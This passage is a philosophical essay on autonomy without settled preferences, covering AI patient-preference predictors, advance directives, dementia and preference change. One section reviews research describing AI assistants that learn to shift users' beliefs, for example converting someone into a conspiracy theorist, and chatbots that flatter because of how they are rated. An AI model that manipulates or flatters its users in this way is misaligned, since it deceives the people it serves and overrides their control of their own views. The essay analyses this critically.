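The two patients look equally consistent, but the first has no preference on 40 of the questions and the second has a preference on all of them. Repeating the questions many times could tell them apart, provided they didn't remember their earlier answers. The second patient's answers would lean clearly one way on every question, while the first patient's would split about evenly on those 40.

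The surrogates' average accuracy looks better if many patients are like the first one. Out of 100 questions, she has a view on 60 and no settled view on the other 40. A surrogate who answers 68 of the 100 correctly will get about 20 of those 40 right by chance. His other 48 correct answers are about preferences she really has, so he gets about 80 per cent of those right.

Ignoring how consistently people answer can also make a machine seem more accurate than a relative. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people and had a language model answer a social survey as each of them would. The model matched about 69 per cent of people's answers. People repeated about 81 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's accuracy score of about 85 per cent. Earp and colleagues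 say that 85 per cent accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the surrogates' 68 per cent has not been adjusted in this way. If patients repeat 80 per cent of their answers, the same adjustment would raise it to 85 per cent.

### Predicting from other people

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from survey data. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various situations, find out how the answers vary with characteristics such as age and sex, and use the patient's own characteristics to estimate what she would choose. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that such a predictor, using only basic demographic data, could be as accurate as human surrogates.

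Suppose 80 out of 100 people like the patient would refuse life support in her condition. The predictor would recommend refusing for all 100 and be wrong about 20 of them. Critics object that it would ignore the patient's own reasons. E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler argued in 2022 that such autonomy-based objections are not a good reason to reject the predictor. Their conclusion is plausible if surrogates use the predictor only as evidence. A surrogate who knows nothing else about a patient has reason to think she probably shares a very common preference, and can revise that judgment if her sister produces a letter showing that she wanted something else.

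One problem with relying on it more heavily is that the 80 per cent are people who answered when somebody asked them. If the patient never formed a view, we may be able to predict from the figure what she would have said in a survey, but it isn't the probability that she wanted to refuse.

The data used to train a predictor may also reflect more than people's preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences. A predictor trained on such orders could predict that a Black patient probably wants resuscitation, when the patients in its data may have avoided signing an order for fear of getting worse care.

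### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version. They would further train a large language model on material from or about one patient, such as her emails, health records and interview answers, to predict what she would choose. They call this a "digital psychological twin" and have not yet completed a detailed prototype.

In tests so far, related systems have been about as accurate as surrogates. In a proof of concept published in *NEJM AI*, Georg Starke and colleagues used a different kind of machine learning to predict people's preferences about resuscitation, with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy. Starke and Ralf Jox had earlier thought it too optimistic to expect a personalised predictor to overcome its technical problems in the near future. Earp and colleagues find it ironic that the two then helped build something like one.

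In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, now an old model, predicted about 70 per cent of treatment choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample questions to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they derived from real people's choices about cancer care. Each patient made 48 choices between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Such a test can show whether a model picks up a pattern in somebody's choices, but not whether it gets a patient's wishes right, because synthetic patients have no wishes.

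NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports the highest figure, 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. It does not give the number of participants or say whether they answered before seeing the system's suggestions. If they answered afterwards, some of the agreement could be due to the system's influence on them.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor would be of little use even if it worked. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. Suppose that a month earlier she wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A model trained on her messages might predict that she wouldn't want life support, but her family could learn more from the message itself, because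 they could see that it was recent, addressed to someone she trusted, and part of a long and serious conversation.

If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, using patterns it learned from other people. Marchegiani imagines that it has picked up a correlation between refusing life support, ordering Chinese food and watching horror films. If Alice likes Chinese food and horror films, the model may predict that she would refuse life support, and her family may think the prediction reflects something she said. They can't reliably check, because a model trained like this can't trace its answer to a particular message.

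Marchegiani suggests using AI to search the patient's messages instead. Her Patient Preference Retriever would show the family relevant statements word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. This would make mistakes easier to catch. In their own example of how a prediction could be explained, Earp and colleagues similarly imagine an explanation that cites an email. In it, a patient, John, said he would never want to live like a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. The explanation is useful because John's family can look for the email.

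But retrieving evidence about a patient also requires interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample output, Alice's registration as an organ donor is listed as evidence that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, though many donors would want doctors to try everything first and register only in case that fails. Her remark that faith is a big part of who she is counts as evidence that she may have wanted treatment, but whether it supports that depends on what her faith teaches. A family reading these lists would already be relying on someone else's interpretation of Alice.

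The dilemma also leaves out evidence that falls short of a stated wish. Friends can often tell what someone would want from, for example, how she coped with an earlier illness or what she gave up to go on working. Showing the family this evidence is useful, but they still have to work out from it what she would want. Marchegiani's argument doesn't settle whether they would do this better or worse than a machine.

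In Marchegiani's hardest case, Alice contradicts herself. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often said that she agreed. Recently she has told a close friend that she is losing her faith and rethinking the question, but she still repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgement. Marchegiani expects a model trained on Alice's messages to follow the view that appears most often and predict that Alice wants to stay on life support.

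That would be a bad way to decide, since what Alice said out of fear shouldn't outweigh what she said in confidence just because she said it more often. But the friend's evidence doesn't show that Alice wanted to refuse life support. She was rethinking her view and may not have reached a new one. If so, the most accurate report is that she doubted her old preference but had not replaced it. A predictor limited to yes or no can't express this, but a retriever could at least show the family the evidence of her doubts.

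### Is an accurate prediction a form of respect?

According to Marchegiani, the ethicist Annoni thinks that following a predictor wouldn't be enough to respect patients' autonomy, even if it was always right about what they would have chosen. In Annoni's view, autonomy requires a patient to express her preference through a specific act of self-determination, and her habits and inclinations are not such acts. Earp and colleagues reply that a personalised predictor draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour, and so stays connected to her real values.

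Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, argue more generally that the usual reasons for letting people choose for themselves don't carry over to choices they only would have made. People can enjoy making their own decisions, but an unconscious patient feels nothing. People often know their own interests best, but a surrogate doesn't have the patient's knowledge. People take responsibility for what they choose, but nobody becomes responsible for a decision merely because she would have made it.

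Broström and Johansson argue that even if choosing for oneself is good in itself, following a hypothetical choice need not achieve a weaker form of that good, because something can closely resemble a good thing and have none of its value. Their example is singing almost in tune, which is often unbearable. They also point out that we call a doctor paternalistic if he treats a competent patient without asking her because he knows that she would agree, even if he is right. If matching her choice doesn't respect her autonomy in that case, it is hard to see why it would once she can no longer decide for herself.

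This comparison shows that a prediction can't take the place of consent. But the doctor wrongs the competent patient mainly by ignoring her when he could have asked. Nobody ignored Fox in that way. He had a view about what should happen to him if he became hopelessly unconscious, and his friend acted on that view, not just on a theory about him. Fox wasn't exercising autonomy at the time, but his friend was still respecting his wishes, as people do when they carry out a dead woman's will.

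An accurate prediction can match a preference the patient held, as with Fox, or only what she would have said if asked about something she had never considered. In the second case, there was no preference for the surrogate to honour. He may still have good reason to follow the prediction, since it draws on her ways of thinking and not on his own tastes, but he would be using it to make a decision she had left open.

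It also matters how the surrogate uses the prediction. Suppose two predictors correctly predict that Alice would refuse life support, one from her message to her friend and the other from her taste in films. If Alice had written the opposite to her friend, only the first predictor's answer would have changed. A surrogate who follows the second predictor whatever else he learns is like the host who keeps bringing fruit because of her notes, and his model matches Alice only by luck. A surrogate who would stop relying on that predictor if he found her message is still trying to do what she wanted.

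According to Earp and colleagues, Starke and Jox think that respecting a patient requires more than this. It requires understanding and applying the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which takes rich experience of her as a person. Earp and colleagues answer with the example of Grandpa, who wants no treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery. Knowing this helps, they say, even if nobody knows why he wants it. They are right about the situation Grandpa described. His reasons become important when the situation is slightly different, for instance if his chance of recovery is 30 per cent, or if he would recover his mind but not his speech, because someone who knew only his rule would have no basis for deciding what he would want.

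The simplest way to get closer to Annoni's standard is to use the predictor earlier, while the patient is still competent. Earp and colleagues take up a suggestion that it could draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve. Her approval would be her own act, and her corrections would show where the model was wrong. NUS Medicine is developing its system partly for this use. The system shows people which values lie behind each recommendation and where their answers conflict, and it allows for their priorities to change with the situation. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to train an AI agent to act as their proxy in planning future care. They concluded that designers would need to moderate users' expectations and provide for oversight, including rules about when an agent should stop acting for someone.

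A signed directive would not remove every doubt. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes patients more likely to receive care that fits their goals. Patients may also accept the predictor's draft without thinking, as people often do with defaults. If a patient changes three of the predictor's answers and explains why, her surrogate has good reason to believe that she meant the rest. If she signs the draft in a minute without reading it, the surrogate has her authority to follow it but has learned very little about what she wants.

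## Whose preferences count when the person changes or is changed?

A patient can read her advance directive carefully, agree with all of it, and disagree with it ten years later. Her preferences may have been consistent on each occasion, unlike those of the guest at the dessert counter. The difficulty is deciding which preference has authority, as with the worker who spends at 25 and regrets it at 65.

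Learning more about her won't settle which wish to follow, because someone with a complete record of both would still have to choose between them. So this conflict doesn't support the existence version of the argument. The conflict would also remain if nobody had to rely on a model of her.

### The nobleman's wife and Margo's doctors

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Suppose that in middle age he asks her to let him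 keep the land. She knows exactly what he wants now and what he wanted then.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argues that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological connections, which come in degrees. Where the connections are weak, a past commitment may bind the later self less. This doesn't clearly help the wife decide what to do. If her husband is now almost a different person from the young socialist he was, then the young socialist was giving away someone else's land. But her husband also can't release her from her promise, because she made it to the young socialist.

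Dementia can put doctors in a similar position. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) asks whether a patient's earlier refusal of treatment should stand even if she now pleads to be treated. He argues that people should be free to make decisions others think are bad for them because this lets them shape their lives by their own values. He doesn't think the whole reason is that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let them do what they themselves think is bad for them, such as smoking. If it were the whole reason, an old directive would count for little, because its author was guessing about a condition she had never been in. But a woman who cares about her life as a whole will care how it ends. On Dworkin's view, if dementia later destroys her ability to see a choice as part of a whole life, her new wishes can't cancel the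 directive she wrote when she had that ability.

Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. If the man is of sound mind when he needs blood and begs for it, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, because he has changed his decision. But if an accident has left him temporarily deranged when he begs, and he will be appalled once he recovers, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy. Dworkin would still give blood to a man of sound mind who was certain to regret it the next day. He infers that the difference depends on whether the man still had the capacity to change his decision, not on his later regret. A patient with permanent dementia has lost that capacity.

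Dworkin later applied this view to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, had described in 1991. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped about from day to day, and painted the same picture again and again. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that Margo, years earlier, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she became demented. In his view, respect for her autonomy would then require her doctors to let her die of a treatable illness.

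The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would treat Margo, who enjoys her days. Dresser doubts that most people plan their lives as a whole in the way Dworkin describes. Margo may also have known little about dementia when she signed the directive and expected it to be miserable, and she can no longer learn that she was wrong.

The Witness case supports Dworkin less than he suggests. It shows that expected regret isn't enough to override a competent man's request, but leaves open whether regret matters when the man is deranged. A deranged Witness who recovers will have to live with what his doctors did, whereas Margo will never recover and be appalled. Dworkin's conclusion also applies to fewer patients than it seems to, because he requires an actual past decision made with the patient's present circumstances in mind, and says that most people with dementia never made one. If Margo had pictured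 only misery when she signed, her doctors could reasonably doubt that she meant her refusal to cover a contented life with dementia. But if she had foreseen the contentment and refused treatment anyway, both of her wishes would be clear, and the doctors would have to decide between them.

### Weighing one's own selves

Sometimes people know in advance that a decision will change what they value. Some of these decisions lead to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. As Ammann (2023) explains in *Premise one*, these experiences change a person, including her values, in ways she can't fully anticipate, and becoming a parent is a standard example. A woman who values her freedom may know that most parents wouldn't undo their choice, but she doesn't yet care about the things that would make her agree with them.

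The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that she treat herself as a group of selves with different values, and choose for the group. He reached this view after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. Each self scores each option, and the woman takes a weighted average. Suppose the scores out of ten are:

| | Past self | Present self | Later self living that life |
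|---|---|---|---|
| Having a child | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Not having a child | 4 | 8 | 6 |

In the last column, 9 is the score she would give as a mother and 6 the score she would give if she had stayed childless. If her past self has 10 per cent of the weight, her present self 60 and her later self 30, having a child scores 5.1 and not having one scores 7.0. If her present and later selves swap weights, having a child scores 6.9 and not having one 6.4, so she should have the child. With her past self's weight fixed at 10 per cent, having a child scores higher when her present self's weight is below about 36 per cent.

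So somebody has to choose the weights. Pettigrew wrote in a project description for the University of Bristol that finding the right weights would be the major work of the book. If the woman chooses them by her present values, her present self still decides. If she asks all her selves what the weights should be, she needs another set of weights to combine their answers. The selves might also use the scale differently, as the adviser who had lived in both a village and Paris might.

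She doesn't always need exact weights. If she would score motherhood only 5 as a mother, staying childless would score higher however she divided the remaining 90 per cent between her present and later selves. But in the original example she has to choose the weights, and someone deciding for her can't claim to have derived them from her preferences.

### When the helper makes the preference

A harder case arises when a helper's act produces the preference that people later use to judge that act. The nobleman's wife didn't turn him against socialism, and Margo's doctors didn't cause her dementia. The cafeteria director, however, affects what customers want for one lunch, and a teacher or parent can have a lifelong effect on what someone wants.

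Suppose an uncle offers to pay for his niece's music lessons. She has no preference between the violin and the piano, and he has to book one or the other. After five years of lessons, she would score the instruments like this:

| | Violin | Piano |
|---|---|---|
| After violin lessons | 9 | 5 |
| After piano lessons | 5 | 9 |

He books the violin lessons. At eighteen she thanks him and says she can't imagine having played anything else. She means it, and she does prefer the violin now. But she would have thanked him just as warmly for the piano, so her thanks can't show that he was right to choose the violin over it.

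If the niece could have come to prefer either instrument, it adds nothing to say that the lessons only brought out a latent preference for the violin. Ammann considers a similar suggestion about children's values. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to think that only a powerful state can keep the peace. If her early feelings could develop either way, they don't already contain one of the adult views.

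*The Desire Machine* discusses choices like this, in which a person can acquire either of two desires and each would favour the life in which she has it. One way to break the tie is to favour the desire that is easier to satisfy, such as wanting to take up woodworking rather than wanting to go to Mars. But the easiest desires to satisfy are those that events have already satisfied. By this reasoning, a person should enter a machine that makes her want whatever actually happens, which would leave her content and with no motive to change anything. The uncle could likewise save his money by training his niece to want no lessons.

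The paper's solution is that some desires are more fitting than others, and that satisfying a fitting desire does more for a person's well-being. The paper acknowledges that this standard doesn't depend on what the person actually wants. An uncle who used it would therefore be acting out of care for his niece, not following her preferences.

Her later opinion can sometimes support his choice. Suppose that after piano lessons she would score the violin 8 and the piano 5, because she would dislike practising alone and envy the violinists in the school orchestra. Then she would be glad of his choice only if he chose the violin. Her approval would be informative because she would prefer the violin whichever lessons he chose.

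Even then, we should check why the two later opinions agree. If the uncle praised the violin every Sunday, his praise might lead her to prefer it whichever lessons she took. He would need to know what she would have thought if he had kept quiet.

### Machines that influence their users

Computer scientists have had to define this problem precisely, because a machine that learns to satisfy people can also learn to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order her some. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her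 earlier self.

In the usual mathematical description, an assistant's actions change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything about the person that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function. The assistant's action a can then change both the world's state s and the person, with probabilities given by

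T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a).

They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every set of preferences θ the person could come to have. The uncle's original choice is ambiguous if the only preferences his niece could come to have are those she would have after violin lessons and those she would have after piano lessons. It would not be ambiguous if she would prefer the violin after either kind of lesson.

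Their main example is Bob, whom an assistant can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. He scores the first showing at −100, but once he believes the material, he scores each further showing at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, showing him the material at every step totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. So an assistant that maximizes the total of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it plans over at least three steps.

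Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts, and find a flaw in every one. Five of them show the pattern:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converting him pays, because he then enjoys the material |
| Bob's at the end | The assistant may change him in any way that leaves him pleased |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant keeps him one even if he has doubts |
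| Bob's as it would have developed without the assistant | The assistant can't help him reach better views than he would have reached alone |
| Every evaluation Bob could come to have | The assistant may be unable to do anything |

An assistant that goes by the person's first evaluation can also change him. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. Unlike Bob, who would approve of his conversion afterwards, Derek would not approve of the change.

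The rule in the last row is the most cautious. It allows a course of action π only if every θ scores it at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected score of π under θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under θ, for every θ.

If the niece would prefer lessons in either instrument to no lessons, whatever happened to her, the uncle may book lessons, but the rule doesn't determine which instrument he should choose. If she would have taken up football in the absence of music lessons and been glad of it, he may not book any. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so an assistant that followed it would probably often do nothing.

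These examples are deliberately simple and show only that each rule can fail. Carroll and colleagues think the methods in use when they wrote resembled some of the rules. Training recommendation systems to increase clicks over time was similar to going by the user's evaluation at each moment. The standard way of training chatbots had people rate finished answers. This was closer to going by the evaluation at the end, which may help explain why chatbots flatter.

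Carroll and colleagues give their imaginary assistants knowledge of every preference a person could have and of how each action would change it. The difficulty remains, so they conclude that it comes from preference change and not from uncertainty about what people want. A perfect model of Bob would predict that he will object to the material now and approve of it later, but the assistant would still have to decide which opinion to act on.

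### Telling fair influence from unfair

Most people think it would be wrong to convert Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same scores could describe a change we would welcome. Suppose Bob hates exercise but would love it after one unpleasant session. If his scores for exercise matched his scores for the conspiracy material, a rule based only on the scores would have to treat the two cases alike.

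One might say that conversion takes Bob away from his true preferences, while exercise brings him closer to them. Some proposals rely on a similar idea. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which considers people whose moral judgements shift over time, argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes and might ignore illegitimate ones. It suggests counting a later answer when that answer reflects the person's "well-formed preferences", for instance because she had considered all the information by then. This is sensible if she had overlooked something earlier. But the niece could know everything about both instruments and still have no preference between them until she had lessons.

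We can still identify some unfair influence on her. Suppose the uncle wants a violinist in the family and falsely tells her that the piano ruins people's hands. He wrongs her, even though she had no preference for the piano for him to override. A friend can also fairly move someone away from a settled preference by pointing out something true. So we can't separate fair from unfair influence by asking whether the change fits the person's true preferences.

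The same objection applies to what *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves its users' wishes towards whatever is commercially or politically valuable, then appears to serve them by satisfying those wishes. Even if the users had no view beforehand, somebody would still be using them for his own ends and presenting it as service.

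Ammann looks at how a change comes about, asking how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. A man who is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something might go to concerts until he loves it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, which means working towards a value that one does not yet fully grasp. If a cult used drugs and psychological pressure to make him love jazz, his taste would be the same but the process would be objectionable. The case would be less clear if a recommendation system kept showing him jazz videos until he was obsessed, because nobody would have forced him to watch, but the system would have selected the videos largely to keep him watching.

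*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI systems should also avoid preventing legitimate changes. This rules out simply freezing people's values. An assistant that hid every book likely to change a reader's politics would leave her preferences intact but take away her chance to revise them.

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how an AI system may change a person. It shouldn't set her everyday wants against her deeper commitments. She should endorse the result at the end. The system should limit how much and how fast it changes her preferences, relative to some baseline. It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

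The endorsement rule has the weakness that the uncle's case exposed, because the niece would endorse either instrument in the end. The limit on the amount of change depends on the baseline used to measure it, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies. For an AI tutor, it might be what a human tutor would have done. If it were no teaching at all, every good teacher would count as a large influence. Kanwal and Tran also admit that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction. The rule about facts is easier to apply without knowing what the person wants, since the uncle's lie breaks it whatever his niece prefers.

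Kanwal and Tran still have the system aim at the person's "true experienced well-being", which nobody can observe directly. But a designer could adopt their limits on deceiving her and closing off her options without believing that she has a complete hidden ranking. He would need to make a moral judgement about how to treat her, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits involve such judgements.

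People could supply some of these standards themselves. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. This is a real preference, like Nora's view about how her adviser should decide, and a helper can respect it even if the person has no preference between the options.

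Such preferences can change too, so it is again better to ask in advance. After a year in the cult, a new member may approve of its methods. But a child may be too young to have a view about how adults should influence her, and then other people have to judge whether the process was fair.

A company also can't rely on users' satisfaction ratings to detect whether its AI is changing their behaviour. In the experiments reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalised AI advice changed what people did, but the researchers detected no change in how participants evaluated the AI. Participants whose AI used information about their context also reported feeling more influenced.

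The uncle can do better than wait for his niece's thanks by telling her the truth about both instruments, letting her try each, and paying for the other if she wants to switch in the second year. She might still end up with whichever she happened to try first, so he couldn't say he had discovered what she wanted. But she would have had a say in what she came to want, and she could have told him to stop.

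## Can autonomy be respected without settled preferences?

The niece had no preference between the violin and the piano, but her uncle would still have wronged her by lying about the piano, and he could treat her better by letting her try both. This is hard to explain if respecting someone's autonomy just means honouring her preferences, which is the argument's opening premise, because she had no preference here for him to honour.

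### Choices as well as preferences

People respect more than preferences in one another. Noggle (1999) also lists decisions, choices, ends and goals, and a person can make a decision without having ranked the options. Valdman argues that whatever makes a preference autonomous also gives it a claim on other people, so a helper who follows him has to find out whether a preference is autonomous before acting on it. The obligation he describes doesn't apply where a person has no preference, but he treats it as only one part of respecting her, so some other part would have to guide the helper.

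Grill thinks the helper should respect choices as well. He argues that people are partly what they do, which is why someone who knocks over a badly placed vase should perhaps help pick up the pieces even though she isn't to blame. Swapping one hummus wrap for an identical one is a trivial case, so he also imagines a buyer who studies two houses in detail, finds that their different advantages balance exactly, and buys one. In his view, a friend who then interfered with the purchase would be disrespecting her, even if she ended up better off and he frustrated no preference of hers. Grill thinks the interference would be disrespectful even if she wouldn't have minded it, though less so.

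A preference can also deserve respect when the person hasn't made a choice. A hiker who always prefers fashionable jackets to windproof ones arrives with neither. Her friends have one of each to lend, and she considers the choice between them her friends' decision. Grill thinks they have some reason to lend her the fashionable one, although she hasn't chosen it and it won't do her any good on the hill.

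When a choice conflicts with a preference, the helper has reasons on both sides. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man steps onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that pulling him back would not really infringe his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Grill would also pull him back, but he thinks there is something morally bad about overriding the man's choice. If a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake, a colleague can avoid overriding his choice by telling him about the beef instead of swapping the wrap.

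Grill gives extra weight to what he calls true preferences. To find them, he starts with the relevant preferences someone already has and removes as few as possible, counting strong ones for more, so that the rest could all be satisfied together. Suppose Oedipus preferred marrying Jocasta to marrying any other woman, but preferred marrying any other woman to marrying his mother. Since Jocasta was his mother, Grill's method would remove one of these preferences. The method doesn't imagine a better-informed person or add new preferences, so it avoids the rival ideal selves that gave Nora conflicting advice.

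But it has an awkward result for Jehovah's Witnesses. Grill believes the earthly paradise many of them hope for will not come, so he drops the preference for living in it. A patient's wish to recover may then outweigh her objection to blood, which would give doctors some reason to transfuse her against her choice, though her choice and her actual preferences would still count against it. But a doctor who reasoned this way would be using his own view of her religion to decide which of her preferences was true.

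Grill's account helps the host at the dessert counter mainly after her guest has acted. If he takes the cake, she should leave it on his plate. Before he reaches for anything, there is no choice or preference of his for her to go by.

### Control and endorsement

Other accounts of autonomy concern how a person arrives at her preferences. Hausman and Welch define autonomy as control over one's own evaluations and choices, and they think rational persuasion leaves this control intact. The host can tell her guest that the cake is stale without reducing his control, because he can weigh that for himself. If she moves the cake to the back because she knows he won't look that far, she takes some control away from him, even if she does it for his benefit.

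A person can have this kind of control while she is still forming a preference, so a helper can respect it before she has ranked her options. But the line between persuading and steering isn't sharp. A surgeon who truthfully reports how many patients survive has given a reason for the operation, but has also framed the choice.

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt suggested that we look at what people want to want. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving didn't move him to smoke. On Frankfurt's view, he acts freely when he acts on the desire he wants to act on. This would give a helper grounds that the smoker's behaviour alone couldn't provide for siding with his resolve. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) objects that accounts of this kind blur the difference between the desires that are a person's own and those that should be her own if she is to be autonomous. Even if the smoker would be freer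 without his craving, it may be as much his own as his resolve is.

People can also lack endorsements in the same cases where they lack preferences. For example, a guest who has no preference between cake and fruit probably has no settled view about which he would like to prefer.

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, assumes that a person's preferences must in some sense be her own, although nobody is self-made. His test looks at how she came to have them. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it, as long as nothing stops her from reflecting on it honestly. The niece could look back on her trial lessons without objecting, but she would probably object if she found out her uncle had lied.

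This test also helps with people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes are sour. Someone who deliberately learns to love her small flat can approve of how she came to love it. The fox would find it harder to keep despising the grapes if he noticed that he began to despise them because he couldn't reach them.

A helper can apply Christman's test before the person has any preference by avoiding methods that would stop working if she noticed them. But several acceptable methods may remain. The niece might not object to starting with either the violin or the piano, even if she would end up preferring whichever came first.

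### More options

A helper could also give a person more options instead of trying to work out what she wants. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains Sugden's opportunity criterion, which holds that a person is better off whenever she gains an option and loses none. Sugden wants to address his advice to citizens rather than to a planner, and he thinks each citizen can see that more opportunity is in her interest without knowing what she will want later.

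Following Sugden, the host could add rice pudding to the counter and let her guest help himself. She wouldn't have to work out the best order for the desserts, because changing the order doesn't change his options. For the same reason, putting the fruit where hardly anyone will look wouldn't violate Sugden's criterion, as long as the guest can still reach it.

She also cannot use it to compare a counter that has cake and fruit with one that has cheese, pudding and biscuits, because neither has everything the other has. Thoma notes that Sugden offers no other way to rank such sets of options. This limits its use in policy, where giving people one option often means taking away another.

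Even a change that clearly gives someone more options can be worthless or harmful. Few shoppers gain anything from a tenth brand of table salt. If a smoker has asked his wife to keep cigarettes out of the house, she would give him another option by buying some, but she would ignore his request. A night cashier may be safer without a key to the safe, because robbers can't force her to open it.

A defender of Sugden could reply that people should have the opportunity to limit their own options. That is plausible, but to apply it we have to know what the smoker has decided, and we can't learn that by counting the options he has.

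Sugden also suggests that most people identify with the self that buys and sells more than with the self that makes plans. Grill answers that only a self capable of reflection could identify with anything. He doubts that such a self would identify with all of its choices and none of its unfulfilled preferences, since it knows many of those choices were mistakes.

### Consent and defaults

Instead of giving people more options, a helper could act only with their informed consent. Some people have suggested this for AI systems, as an alternative to inferring a user's goals and pursuing them. The machine would carry out a plan only if the user wanted it to and understood the consequences. Since the machine may be unable to predict exactly what it will do, the user might have to consent to a range of possible plans and their probabilities.

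This definition still includes wanting, but it need not require preferences, because people can agree to something without ranking it above the alternatives. The niece can agree to start with the violin while having no preference between the instruments, and there is still a fact about what she agreed to.

But consent, like preferences, varies with how people are asked. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Some had to imagine moving to a state where people had to sign up to be donors, and 42 per cent agreed to donate. Others had to imagine a state where everybody was a donor unless they opted out, and 82 per cent stayed on as donors. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79 per cent agreed. Switching from the default took only a click, so effort can't explain much of the difference.

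Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Fewer than 30 per cent of people counted as having consented where they had to sign up, compared with more than 85 per cent where the law presumed consent. Actual donations differed much less. They estimated that presuming consent raised the donation rate by about 16 per cent.

Later studies cast doubt even on that. In 2019 Arshad, Anderson and Sharif compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in deceased donation between those with presumed consent and those without. In 2024 Mattea Dallacker and colleagues found that switching to presumed consent had not increased donation in five countries. One likely reason is that doctors in many of these countries still ask the family. A default can therefore change how many people a government records as consenting without changing much else.

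Someone's failure to opt out of a default is poor evidence that she has made up her mind. We can still rely on consent, because a helper can ask her for an actual answer. A surgeon, for example, can tell his patient both the survival rate and the death rate, ask her to decide, and let her change her mind before the operation. If he gives only the survival rate, knowing that she would refuse if she heard the death rate, he has largely made the decision himself. If she hears both and agrees, the decision is hers, even if she might have decided differently on another day.

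### Who makes up the person's mind

Suppose a registrar asks a new mother for her baby's name before she has chosen one. Her sister is sure that she will choose Rose, and may well be right. If the registrar writes down "Rose" because of this prediction, he makes a decision that was the mother's to make, although he overrides no preference of hers. If she had already chosen Rose and sent her sister to say so, he would only be recording her decision. Her authority to decide matters more in the first case, where she has not yet decided.

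We may therefore have more reason to defer to people if their preferences are constructed. A helper with a perfect copy of a complete ranking stored in someone's head could in principle serve her without asking. But if she forms her preference by making up her mind, he can at best predict the result. The fact that people have no preference about something is a reason to let them form one, and a planner would need some further reason to form it for them.

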